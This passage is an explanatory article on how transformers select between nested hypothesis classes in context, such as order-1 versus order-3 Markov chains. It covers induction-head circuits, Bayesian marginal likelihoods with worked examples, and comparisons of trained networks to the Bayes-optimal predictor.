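# How transformers choose between simple and complex hypotheses in context: what is known about the circuits and the training dynamics

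## What is being chosen in context, and what is still unknown about how?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, reads a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for each symbol that could come next. Suppose the symbols are a, b and c, and the sequence comes from an order-1 Markov chain, a random process in which each symbol depends only on the one just before it. Describing this chain takes three lists of probabilities, one for what follows each symbol. In an order-3 chain, each symbol depends on the three before it, so the description takes 27 lists, one for each possible triple.

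Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain. If, among the 27 lists of next-symbol probabilities, the nine for triples ending in a are identical, and the same holds for b and for c, the order-3 chain behaves exactly like an order-1 chain. A sequence from an order-1 source is therefore always consistent with the order-3 description, and a network could use either description to predict the next symbol, but the predictions would differ. In a prompt of 300 symbols, each single symbol appears about 100 times on average, which gives a fairly steady estimate of how often b follows a. Each triple appears only about 11 times, so estimates based on triples are noisier. If the source is order-1, that extra noise brings no benefit. The steadier order-1 estimate is missing something if the source is order-3, because it ignores how the next symbol depends on the two earlier symbols in the triple, however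 long the prompt is.

A hypothesis class is a family of rules that could have produced the prompt, such as all order-1 chains. Two classes are nested when the larger one contains every rule in the smaller. The counts that go with these classes are called n-gram statistics. Bigram statistics count how often each symbol followed earlier occurrences of the prompt's last symbol, and tetragram statistics do the same for its last three symbols. Complexity selection means predicting with the smallest class that explains the prompt when larger classes also explain it.

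Transformers can choose between simple and complex hypotheses in context. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a mixture of order-1 and order-3 sequences. They found that the trained networks use bigram statistics to predict on order-1 prompts and tetragram statistics on order-3 prompts.

### Inside a transformer

Text enters a transformer as tokens, the units of its vocabulary. In the Markov case each symbol is one token. The network turns each token into a vector, and that vector is the starting content of the residual stream at the token's position. A stack of layers then acts on the stream. Each layer contains several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each of these reads the stream and adds its own output back into it. After layer ℓ the stream holds

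$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has gone in. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) Written out over all layers, the stream is the starting vector plus everything that any component has added so far. A result from layer 1 is therefore still available to layer 5. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give this additive structure as a main reason why transformers suit such research: one can split the computation into contributions from separate parts.

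Attention heads move information between positions. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of each position up to that point, and a softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head outputs the weighted average of the values, so the queries and keys determine which positions it reads from and the values determine what it moves. The MLP works on each position separately and can transform what attention has brought there. After the last layer, a linear map and a final softmax turn the stream at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

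The matrices in these operations are the network's weights, which start out random. Training runs the network on a batch of sequences and, at each position, computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats for thousands of batches.

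Deora and colleagues drew a new chain for every training sequence. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, use the same kind of set-up and point out that a model can then learn from training only what the sequences have in common, which is the family of sources and how its members are distributed. It has to get the probabilities of the particular chain from the prompt. Adapting to a task from examples in the prompt, with the weights unchanged, is called in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two uses of the term. Some researchers mean the ability to pick up a specific task from a few examples, and others mean the general fact that loss falls as the prompt gets longer. The difference hardly matters for Markov prompts, since the chain is the only thing a model can learn from a longer prompt.

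### The induction head

A circuit is a set of network components, with the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best understood one in transformers is the induction head, and it takes two attention heads in different layers. Consider the five tokens

K A B M A

and the prediction of a sixth. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before and copies that token's identity into the stream. The third position, which holds B, now also carries the information "A came before this". In the later layer, the head at the fifth position sends out a query built from its own token, A, and the query matches keys that encode "A came before this". The third position has such a key. The head therefore attends to the third position, reads the value there, which encodes B, and raises the probability of B as the sixth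 token.

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random sequences, attends to tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current token and makes the attended token more likely as output. If B followed A earlier, the head raises the probability of B when A appears again. This works for any A and B, so the rule isn't a stored table of which words tend to follow which. The circuit needs two layers because the second head's attention depends on information that the first head writes.

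If A has occurred many times, the second head can spread its weight evenly over all the positions that followed an A. Its output is then an average over the continuations, which is the bigram statistic. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, call this version a statistical induction head and found one in small networks trained on Markov chains.

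Ablation experiments, which remove a component's output or replace it with something uninformative and measure the effect on predictions, also provide causal evidence for induction heads in language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on synthetic sequences when the outputs of all their induction heads were set to zero. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did far worse than before. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

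None of this yet explains how transformers choose between simple and complex hypotheses. A circuit that matches one previous token supplies bigram statistics, and a circuit that matches three supplies tetragram statistics. A network could hold both in its residual stream at once. Some mechanism must then determine how much each contributes to the output, and it is not obvious which part of a plain induction head would do that.

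### The two open questions

Deora and colleagues end their paper by asking which circuit components perform the selection, and how the dynamics of gradient descent lead to it.

The plain induction head's circuit, described above, and its training dynamics are both fairly well understood, at least in small networks. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a minimal copying task with a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of the induction head. Within those three, the time until the head appears grows with the square of the prompt's length. This is an unusually complete account of how a circuit forms, but it covers only copying, not a choice between rival hypothesis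 classes.

Selection is much further from such an account. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, trained networks on prompts that list inputs and outputs of an unknown function on 16 symbols. The function was either an arbitrary one-to-one mapping or an involution, a mapping that undoes itself when applied twice. Every involution is a one-to-one mapping, so the classes are nested. A network with 2.8 million parameters matched the uncertainty of the exact Bayesian predictor to within about 0.01 bit. Dalal and colleagues suspect that something like an induction head is responsible, since detecting an involution requires checking whether the current input appeared earlier as an output. They offer this only as an interpretation and leave ablating heads and identifying a circuit to future work.

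### Matching a rule, being able to compute it, and computing it

It is easy to slide between three statements that need quite different evidence:

- The network's outputs match those of a rule.
- Some setting of the weights would compute the rule.
- A trained network does compute the rule.

The results of Dalal and colleagues on involutions support the claim about outputs, as do those of Feder and Urbanke, who tested the match more severely than most. They used the Bayesian predictor to calculate how badly a trained transformer should do on sequences from outside its training family, with the token labels scrambled. In one such test, the predicted lasting loss was 2.237 bits per token above that of a predictor that knows the source, and the transformer's was 2.309. Yet they write that "agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation", where the posterior is the probability of a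 hypothesis given the prompt.

They are right to hold back, because different computations can give the same outputs. One network might compute a score for each hypothesis class and weight its bigram and tetragram counts by those scores. Another might mix the counts using a shortcut that matches the scores on typical prompts, without computing them. Comparing the networks' outputs on those prompts would not distinguish them. As Barez and colleagues put it, results on a finite test set do not guarantee any particular mechanism.

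Researchers usually show that suitable weights exist by writing them down by hand. Deora and colleagues do so for a two-layer transformer that computes the n-gram statistics of a prompt, which are only one ingredient of the selection. They also note that relatively few studies have asked whether training ever finds such weights. Another experiment by Dalal and colleagues gives reason to worry that it may not. The prompt began with a key to a code, and the network had to decode a symbol, add a constant in modular arithmetic and encode the result. A network trained on the decoding alone reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps, and other networks learned the arithmetic when the symbols had fixed meanings. A network trained on the combination reached 18.6% after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The experiment doesn't prove that weights for the combined task exist at that size,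 but it suggests that training can fail on a combined task even when networks can learn each part separately.

To show that a trained network computes a rule, researchers have to intervene on its internals. Gibson and colleagues did this with a trained two-layer transformer, which they treated as a graph with attention blocks and MLPs as nodes and the vectors passed between them as edges. They replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over a batch of prompts and measured how much the prediction changed. The edges that mattered formed a sparse circuit, and networks restricted to such circuits, with minor alterations, kept much of their performance. But Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit found this way may be only one of several that contribute to a behaviour.

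### Simplicity in the prompt and simplicity in training

"Transformers prefer simple explanations" can also mean two things. One is about how a trained network with fixed weights selects a different hypothesis class for different prompts. It predicts with bigram statistics when given an order-1 prompt and with tetragram statistics when given an order-3 prompt. Deora and colleagues asked about this kind of selection.

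The other meaning concerns the strategy, or general way of solving the training tasks, that training builds into the weights. Gibson and colleagues trained their networks only on order-1 chains from a fixed collection, so the networks never had to choose an order, but they could use any of four strategies. A network could memorise the chains and recognise which one had produced the prompt, or it could estimate the probabilities afresh from each prompt. Either approach could use single-symbol frequencies or bigram statistics, which measure how often one symbol follows another. Early in training, nearly all the networks estimated afresh from single-symbol frequencies, the crudest of the four strategies. Later they switched to memorisation if the collection was small, and switched abruptly to bigram statistics if it was large.

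A network can start with crude strategies in training and still show no preference for simple hypotheses in a prompt. When Deora and colleagues trained networks only on order-3 chains, the networks still used tetragram statistics on order-1 prompts. If the architecture had a general bias toward simplicity that carried over to prompts, it should have appeared there.

Feder and Urbanke make the same distinction in their theoretical discussion. They attribute the in-prompt preference to the training distribution, under which a smaller class gets more weight while the evidence is ambiguous, and a network that imitates the ideal predictor reproduces that weighting. The architecture may well have its own bias toward predictors that its random initial weights make likely, but this bias would show only where the network departs from the ideal predictor. To look for it, they suggest using prompts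 on which the evidence for the rival classes is balanced and comparing the weight the network gives each class with the weight Bayes' rule assigns.

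## What would an ideal predictor compute when a simple and a complex hypothesis both fit?

For Markov chains, the weights that Bayes' rule assigns to the simple and complex classes have an exact formula. The formula follows from how the training sequences are generated and from the loss, without a separate assumption that simple rules are better.

### Why the Bayesian prediction has the lowest loss

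In the set-up of Deora and colleagues, a program makes each training sequence in three steps. It first picks an order s, either 1 or 3, with equal probability. Then, for every context (the last s symbols), it picks a list of next-symbol probabilities from a uniform prior, meaning that all lists that sum to one are equally likely. Finally, it generates a sequence from the resulting chain. The network receives only the sequence, not the order or the lists.

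Take one prompt X with two possible symbols. Suppose that b comes next in 70% of the training sequences that begin with X. A network that gives b the probability q has an average loss on this prompt of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), and this is lowest at q = 0.7. The same holds for any number of symbols. Write p(v | X) for the probability that v follows X under the training distribution and q(v | X) for the network's output. The expected loss on X is

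$$\sum_v p(v\mid X)\,[-\log q(v\mid X)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy H(p) does not depend on the network. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q) measures how far the output q is from p, and is zero only when the two are identical. The training loss averages H(p) + KL(p‖q) over all prompts, so a predictor that can output any distribution on any prompt minimises the loss by always outputting p(v | X), which makes it the Bayes-optimal predictor.

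In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) proved this for networks trained on artificial datasets, provided that some setting of the weights can produce p. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) gives the same theorem and points out that it holds for every architecture. The theorem therefore can't show that a transformer can represent the optimum, or that training would find it.

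### The ideal prediction is a weighted mixture

The probability p(v | X) averages over everything that the prompt leaves open, which here means the order and the chain. Grouping the average by order gives

$$p(v\mid X)=\sum_s p(s\mid X)\;p(v\mid X,s), \qquad p(s\mid X)=\frac{\pi(s)\,p(X\mid s)}{\sum_{s'}\pi(s')\,p(X\mid s')}.$$

Here π(s) is the share of order-s sequences in training, and p(s | X) is the posterior probability of order s given X. Combining the predictions of all the classes in this way is called Bayesian model averaging.

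The prediction within one class, p(v | X, s), is almost the n-gram statistic. If the current context has occurred n times and v followed it m times, the prediction is (m + 1)/(n + V), where V is the number of symbols. Adding one to each count has little effect unless the context is rare.

The remaining quantity, p(X | s), is the marginal likelihood. It is the probability of the whole prompt under order s, averaged over all chains of that order:

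$$p(X\mid s)=\int p(X\mid P)\,\pi(P\mid s)\,dP,$$

where P stands for a complete set of next-symbol probabilities.

The ideal predictor always mixes the predictions of both orders, even when one has almost all the weight. On long prompts, the order that generated the sequence usually has a posterior probability close to one, so the predictor appears to choose that order. Its output is then close to bigram statistics if the source is order-1 and tetragram statistics if it is order-3.

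### Where the penalty comes from

The preference for the smaller class comes from the marginal likelihood, since the loss contains no term for complexity and the program above picks both orders equally often. For any class, the probabilities of all possible prompts of a given length must sum to one. A larger class spreads its probability over more kinds of prompt, so it assigns less to the prompts that a smaller class also explains.

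Dalal and colleagues worked out a case that shows this by counting alone. As in their experiment on involutions, the prompt lists inputs and outputs of an unknown function on 16 symbols. The simple class is now the 16 rotations, which shift every symbol by the same number of places around a circle. The complex class is again all one-to-one mappings, about 2 × 10¹³ of them, including the rotations. The first pair has probability 1/16 under either class, so it favors neither.

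Now suppose a second pair fits the same rotation. Its output has probability 1 under the simple class, because the first pair already determines the shift, and 1/15 under the complex class, because 15 outputs are still unused. The ratio of marginal likelihoods is therefore 15 to 1 in favor of the rotation class. A third matching pair multiplies this by 14, giving 210 to 1, and with equal priors the posterior of the rotation class is 0.995. The complex class also contains mappings that fit the data perfectly, but its marginal likelihood is lower because it spreads its probability over outputs that did not occur.

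### An exact example with two symbols

Markov chains complicate this because chains in the larger class can also fit the prompt better. For example, with two symbols, a and b, an order-0 source draws every symbol independently with the same probabilities, like a biased coin. An order-1 source uses one biased coin after a and another after b. All biases are equally likely in advance.

The probability of a particular series of coin tosses with m heads and n tails, averaged over all biases, is m! n!/(m + n + 1)!. *Inferring Markov Chains* (Strelioff, Crutchfield and Hübler) extends this formula to Markov chains of any order with any number of symbols, multiplying together one such factor for each context.

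Let the prompt have 33 symbols and therefore 32 transitions, and suppose each symbol is followed 8 times by a and 8 times by b. Order 0 sees 16 of each symbol, and order 1 sees two sets of 8 and 8:

$$p(X\mid 0)=\frac{16!\,16!}{33!}\approx 5.0\times10^{-11},\qquad p(X\mid 1)=\left(\frac{8!\,8!}{17!}\right)^2\approx 2.1\times10^{-11}.$$

The odds favor order 0 by about 2.4 to 1. The best-fitting chain of each order is the same fair coin here, so the whole difference comes from averaging over the chains in each class. Most order-1 chains have two unequal coins, which fit this prompt badly.

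Suppose instead that a follows a 12 times and b follows a 4 times, while a follows b 4 times and b follows b 12 times. The marginal likelihood for order 0 stays the same because the total counts of a and b are unchanged. The marginal likelihood for order 1 rises to (12! 4!/17!)², or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁹, so order 1 is favored by about 21 to 1. The table also includes an intermediate case. Its ratios are order 1 to order 0, and its last two columns assume equal priors.

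| After each symbol: same / other | Ratio for the best-fitting chains | Ratio of marginal likelihoods | Posterior of order 1 | Predicted chance that the last symbol repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 8 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 10 / 6 | 2.7 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 12 / 4 | 66 | 21 | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The best-fitting order-1 chain always fits at least as well as the best-fitting order-0 chain, since every order-0 chain is also an order-1 chain, so fit alone would never favour order 0. *Detecting Memory and Structure in Human Navigation Patterns Using Markov Chain Models* (2014) makes this point about choosing a Markov order in ordinary statistics, where the analyst must balance fit against the number of parameters. Averaging balances them automatically. With counts of 10 and 6, the best-fitting order-1 chain has 2.7 times the likelihood of the best-fitting order-0 chain, but the marginal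 likelihoods of the two orders are nearly equal, and the ideal prediction lies about halfway between their predictions.

The automatic preference for simpler hypotheses can still fail on short prompts. Strelioff and colleagues compared models of orders 1 to 4 using the expected counts from an order-1 source with two symbols, one of which never occurs twice in a row. With equal priors on the orders, order 1 ranked highest given a reasonable amount of data, but at 100 symbols or fewer they saw a risk of choosing too high an order. Adding an explicit penalty on the number of parameters removed the risk, but more data was then needed before a higher order could be selected.

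### The large-sample formula and its limits

For long prompts, Deora and colleagues use a standard approximation (log is the natural logarithm):

$$\log p(X\mid s)\approx\sum_t\log\hat p(x_t\mid x_{t-1},\dots,x_{t-s})-\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

The sum is the log-likelihood of the best-fitting order-s chain, whose probabilities p̂ are the prompt's n-gram statistics. An order-s chain has V^s contexts with V − 1 free probabilities each, so the penalty is ½ log T per free parameter, where T is the prompt's length. The same paper derives a similar preference for linear regression models of different sizes.

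If the source is order-1, both orders fit a long prompt about equally well, so the preference for order 1 comes from the gap between their penalties, which grows only with log T. If the source is order-3, the order-3 class's advantage in fit grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds any logarithmic penalty. In the two-symbol example, with ten times as many transitions in the same proportions, the 2.4:1 odds for order 0 rise to about 7:1, while the 21:1 odds for order 1 rise to more than 10¹⁷:1. An ideal predictor can therefore recognise a strong dependence on earlier symbols quickly, but it becomes confident only slowly that there is no such dependence.

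In the main experiment of Deora and colleagues, V is 3 and T is 300, so the penalty is about 17 for order 1 and 154 for order 3. These figures are rough because the formula assumes that all 300 symbols help estimate each parameter, but each of the 27 order-3 contexts occurs only about 11 times. The formula also drops terms that don't grow with T, and these add up over 54 parameters.

If the three symbols follow every context as evenly as possible, the exact calculation shows that averaging over parameters lowers the log-likelihood by about 11 for order 1 and about 46 for order 3. The gap is 35, compared with 137 under the approximation. More lopsided counts raise the order-3 figure, though not to the approximation's 154. The evidence for order 1 is still overwhelming when the source is order-1. But if a prompt has a weak order-3 dependence, and the order-3 chain's best log-likelihood is higher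 by 80, for example, the approximation would favour order 1 while the exact calculation could well favour order 3. The exact calculation is therefore the better one for comparing a trained network with the ideal at this length.

### Running scores instead of a penalty

The formula with a penalty could suggest that a network must count parameters somewhere. It needn't. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. This holds within each class too, so

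$$\log p(X\mid s)=\sum_t\log p(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t,s).$$

Each term is the score of one prediction, the log-probability that the order-s rule gave to a symbol before it appeared. The log marginal likelihood is the sum of these scores. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) uses this form to explain how Bayesian model averaging behaves.

On the two-symbol prompt with even counts, the order-0 rule gives each symbol probability (m + 1)/(n + 2), where m is the number of times that symbol has appeared among the n symbols so far. Over the prompt, the numerators run from 1 to 16 for a and again for b, and the denominators run from 2 to 33, so the product of the probabilities is 16! 16!/33!. The total loss is 23.7 for the order-0 rule and 24.6 for the order-1 rule, compared with 22.2 for a predictor that always assigns each symbol probability 1/2.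 The extra loss comes from predictions made while the estimates were still poor, and it is larger for the order-1 rule because that rule must estimate two biases, each from half of the data. In the three-symbol case, the order-3 rule has 27 contexts, and the first time each one appears it can only assign 1/3 to each symbol.

With two classes, the posterior depends only on D, which is the total score of order 1 minus that of order 3, plus log π(1)/π(3). The weight on order 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−D)). A circuit that computed these scores would favour the simpler class without an explicit penalty for complexity.

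However, the scores must come from predictions made before each token is seen. If a circuit instead rescored the prompt using the final n-gram statistics, it would measure best fit. The larger class never does worse on that measure, so the circuit would need a separate penalty for complexity. Alternatively, a circuit could compute the exact score by applying the factorial formula to the final counts, since the formula already includes the averaging.

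The total loss of model averaging exceeds that of the best single class by at most −log π, where π is that class's prior probability. For two classes with equal priors, this is at most one bit over the whole prompt. Yet van Erven and colleagues show that even the best single class can be a poor standard. They used order-1 and order-2 Markov chains to predict the characters of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. The order-1 chain predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that, the order-2 chain predicted better, but the mixture kept predicting like the order-1 chain until about character 310,000, when the two chains' total losses became equal.

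Neither order describes English prose, so neither class was the true one. In the set-up of Deora and colleagues, one of the orders did generate each training sequence, so the mixture has the lowest possible expected loss on those sequences. The mixture is not guaranteed to be optimal on prompts from outside the training distribution, where a network that gave less weight to old scores might predict better.

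### What the compression account adds

*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) connects the same sum to data compression. If a predictor gives a symbol probability p, that symbol can be stored in −log₂ p bits. Prequential coding stores a dataset item by item, each time using a model fitted to all the earlier items, so the total length is the sum of the prediction losses. Training a transformer minimises this sum. The weights act as the learning algorithm, and the activations hold the model fitted to the prompt. Elmoznino and colleagues conclude that next-token training jointly minimises the error and the complexity of the models that a network infers in context.

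The code length equals the training loss exactly, but their argument from there to simplicity is looser. They measure a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which nobody can compute in general. A short prequential code also proves that the data have a short description only if the length of the learning algorithm is included. They acknowledge that the learner produced by training is not identical to one that minimises model complexity directly.

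Their experiments do support the idea that predicting points before seeing them matters. They trained one network to predict new data points and another, with the same architecture, to predict points already in the prompt. Given 15 noisy points from a simple curve, the network trained to predict points in the prompt inferred high-degree polynomials that followed the noise, while the network trained to predict new points inferred simpler curves closer to the true one. With long prompts, the two generalised equally well.

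How short the code gets depends on the model. On a task based on the code-breaking game Mastermind, the architecture made a large difference, and GPT-4 did worse than a baseline that used only the frequencies of the answers in the prompt.

None of this yet explains how a network selects between nested classes. The code length is a single total for the network's own predictions, whereas the ideal mixture compares a separate total for each class. Training can lower the code length without the network learning to compare classes, as happened in the networks that Deora and colleagues trained only on order-3 chains.

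### Four operations for a circuit

The mixture formula implies that any exact implementation, in a transformer or elsewhere, has to carry out four operations:

1. **Statistics for each class.** It must count what followed each context, for contexts of one symbol and of three.
2. **A score for each class.** It must obtain the log marginal likelihood, either by adding up past prediction scores or from the counts.
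3. **A comparison.** It must combine the scores with the training shares and turn them into weights that sum to one.
4. **A weighted prediction.** It must multiply each class's prediction by its weight and add the results.

Computing the score is much more demanding than making the prediction itself, because the score draws on every context in the prompt, while the prediction uses only the counts for the current context. The transformer that Deora and colleagues constructed by hand collects the statistics for all contexts at the last position, with a separate second-layer head for each context. It needs 3 of these heads for order 1 and 27 for order 3, but the network they trained on orders 1 and 3 had only 6 heads per layer.

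Running scores would spread the work across positions. Each position would need only the counts for its own context, and a later head could gather the scores from all positions. Scoring would have to happen one position late, because the network cannot score a prediction until it has read the next symbol. Attention heads also produce weighted averages, while the posterior depends on totals, so the network would have to multiply the average score by the length of the prompt.

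### Why the preference depends on the training tasks

The training distribution affects the ideal prediction in three ways. The largest effect comes from which classes of chain it includes. If training contains only order-3 chains with independently drawn lists of next-symbol probabilities, there is zero chance that all nine contexts ending in the same symbol share a list, as they would in an order-1 chain. The ideal predictor for that distribution therefore uses the smoothed tetragram rule even on order-1 prompts, so the networks trained only on order-3 chains were doing what their training rewarded.

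The shares π(s) matter less, because they add a fixed amount to the difference in scores, and the evidence in a long prompt outweighs it. On a short prompt, they can decide which order is favoured. In the two-symbol example, if order-0 sequences made up only a tenth of training, the odds would go from 2.4 to 1 in favour of order 0 to 3.7 to 1 against it. The same share would change almost nothing on 300 symbols from a typical order-1 or order-3 chain.

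Deora and colleagues nevertheless found large effects on what the networks learned when they varied the share of order-1 sequences from 10% to 90%. The networks learned bigram statistics even when this share was low, but they had more difficulty learning tetragram statistics for order-3 prompts as it rose. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 sequences per step, reduced this difficulty. An ideal predictor for the same mixtures would not have it, so the cause must lie in training.

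The ideal predictor's choice also depends on how chains are distributed within each class, which can break the usual link between complexity and the number of parameters. Suppose every order-1 sequence in the two-symbol training set came from one fixed chain that repeats the last symbol with probability 3/4. On the prompt with counts of 12 and 4, the ratio in favour of order 1 would rise from 21 to about 300, because order 1 would have no unknown biases to average over. Order 1 would then be the more specific hypothesis, even though its rule uses more context. The ideal predictor favours the class that assigned more probability to the prompt before seeing it. With uniform priors on nested Markov chains, that is usually the lowest order that fits.

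## Do trained transformers behave like that ideal predictor?

Deora and colleagues tested whether trained networks switch between bigram and tetragram statistics as the ideal predictor does. Feder and Urbanke compared networks' predictions with the exact Bayesian prediction, but for other families of sources.

### Networks trained on two orders

Deora and colleagues trained their main network on the equal mixture of orders 1 and 3 described above, using three symbols and sequences 300 symbols long. This network has six layers and a residual stream of 192 numbers at each position. They trained a second network, with two layers and 20 heads, on sequences of 200 symbols from orders 1 and 2.

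For each test they drew a new chain, gave the network a sequence from it and recorded the probabilities that the network output after the last symbol. They then calculated the KL divergence between those probabilities and four simple rules: equal probabilities for all symbols, and bigram, trigram and tetragram statistics. (Trigram statistics count what followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols.)

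After enough training, each network's output was closest to the rule for the order that had generated the prompt. A six-layer network with a residual stream 30 numbers wide learned the simple bigram rule but not the more complex tetragram rule, while all the wider ones learned both.

The order-1 result is most convincing on short prompts, where bigram and tetragram statistics differ a lot. On a very long order-1 prompt, both approach the true probabilities, so the two rules make nearly the same predictions and a match with either is weak evidence. A network trained on orders 1 and 3 at 400 symbols stayed close to bigram statistics on order-1 prompts of every length tested, and it was far from tetragram statistics on the short ones.

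When the prompt is long, the ideal mixture puts almost all its weight on one order, so these distances can't distinguish a transformer that averages over the orders from one that picks a single order.

### Prompts from an order that was missing in training

The same network, trained on orders 1 and 3, gave a much less clear result on order-2 prompts. At 300 symbols its output was far from bigram statistics and almost equally far from trigram and tetragram statistics. Deora and colleagues report the relative gap between the smallest and second-smallest divergence, which was 1.618 on order-1 prompts and 1.074 on order-3 prompts. On order-2 prompts it was only 0.107, so the two nearest rules differed in distance by about 11%. On order-4 prompts the network used tetragram statistics, the longest context it had needed in training.

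The ideal predictor for this training mixture has only two classes, order 1 and order 3. Given an order-2 prompt, its posterior should move to order 3 as the prompt grows, because order 3 can represent an order-2 chain and order 1 generally can't. For a typical order-2 chain and 300 symbols, a rough calculation puts the odds for order 3 far above 1,000 to 1. The ideal output would then be the tetragram rule with one added to each count.

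The network's output may therefore differ from the ideal prediction. This is uncertain because Deora and colleagues measured the output's distance from the raw tetragram statistics, not from the ideal mixture. When each context has occurred only about 11 times, the added counts pull the ideal prediction away from those raw statistics. It is also unclear what the network computes here, because a blend of bigram and tetragram statistics can be close to trigram statistics even if no component counts pairs.

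### Is the preference inherent to transformers?

Deora and colleagues suggest that this kind of selection is perhaps an "inherent inductive bias property of transformers trained on diverse task distributions". Their control experiments show that it depends heavily on the diversity of the training tasks. On order-1 prompts, a network trained only on order-3 chains kept using tetragram statistics, and one trained only on order-2 chains used trigram statistics. A regression version of the control gave the same result.

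So neither the transformer architecture nor next-token training produces the preference by itself; the simple class has to be in the training data. Even then, the preference may not be general. Given an order-2 prompt, a network that generally preferred the smallest sufficient order would have used order-2 (trigram) statistics, but the network trained on orders 1 and 3 did not clearly do so. It had learned to choose between the two classes it was trained on, which is all that the training loss rewards.

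LSTMs can also learn this preference. They are recurrent networks that read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward in a fixed-size memory. Deora and colleagues trained them on the same mixture of orders 1 and 3. Large LSTMs selected the right order, but they needed far more capacity than transformers to do it consistently. The fixed memory is a plausible reason, since an LSTM has to keep running counts for 27 contexts while a transformer can look back at the prompt. The comparison suggests that the training mixture creates the preference and the architecture affects how easily a network can learn it.

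### A test with grammars

Deora and colleagues also tested two nested classes of grammars that do not differ in how many preceding tokens they use to predict the next one. In their test prompts, every string has two letters and an end marker. The simple grammar produces only the strings ab and ba, and the complex grammar also produces aa and bb. The string probabilities vary between sequences. The network has four layers and was trained on 50-token sequences. Each prompt stops after the first letter of a new string, so the network must predict the second letter.

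Under the simple grammar, the second letter always differs from the first. Suppose the prompt contains 16 complete strings, eight ab and eight ba, followed by an a. Under the complex grammar alone, the probability of a second a would be 1/10. But the marginal likelihoods favour the simple grammar by 57 to 1, so with equal priors the ideal mixture lowers that probability to about 0.2%. Deora and colleagues found that the network's output closely matched the simple grammar on such prompts. On prompts from the complex grammar, the output was closer to the complex grammar's true probabilities than to the simple grammar's.

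The complex half of this test is easy, because a single aa or bb rules out the simple grammar. The match got worse on very short prompts, but that isn't necessarily a fault. After three strings the odds favor the simple grammar by only 5 to 1, so an ideal predictor would also give the complex grammar some probability.

### Measuring the match in bits

To see how closely a network follows the ideal when the evidence is mixed, one has to calculate the ideal prediction itself. Feder and Urbanke did this for several source families:

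- coins with an unknown bias;
- product sources, in which each token stands for a pair of values and each value follows its own Markov chain;
- uniform-base sources, in which each of 64 tokens has its own list of next-token probabilities and the lists share only a setting, called depth, for how strongly they concentrate on a few tokens;
- shared-base sources, which are similar except that all the lists also lean towards the same common tokens;
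- a pooled mixture of three of these families.

The measure is regret, a predictor's extra loss in bits per token compared with a predictor that knows the source's true probabilities. The ideal predictor also has some regret because it must learn those probabilities from the prompt, so the relevant quantity is the gap between the transformer's regret and the ideal predictor's.

The coin experiment shows that the same architecture can take on different priors. One network was trained only on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and the other on coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both were tested on the same sequences, all from coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8. The first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The difference between the two corresponding Bayesian predictors was 2.290 bits.

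Product sources bear more directly on complexity. In the hardest version, each of 16 tokens stands for a pair of values, the first chosen from two options and the second from eight. The table that assigns tokens to pairs changes with every sequence. Every such source is also an ordinary order-1 chain on 16 symbols, but describing it that way takes 240 free probabilities, while describing it in pairs takes 58. To use the shorter description, a predictor must work out which tokens belong together from about 259 million possibilities.

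The table gives the regret after 1,024 tokens for two training runs of each network.

| Predictor | Training sequences (millions) | Regret, run 1 (bits) | Regret, run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 | 0.107 | 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
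| Bayes, using the pairs | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The two-layer networks did about as well as a Bayesian predictor that misses the hidden structure, even with four times the training. The eight-layer networks almost reached the ideal, but they were also wider, with a residual stream of 512 numbers instead of 128. They had about 26 million parameters, compared with about 0.5 million in the two-layer networks.

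Even the eight-layer networks were further from the ideal in the middle of the prompt, with a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens, about ten times the gap at 1,024. Feder and Urbanke point out that at 256 tokens the posterior over the possible pairings is neither flat nor concentrated on one answer. If the same holds for Markov orders, tests on long prompts will miss the largest errors.

### When the family itself is unknown

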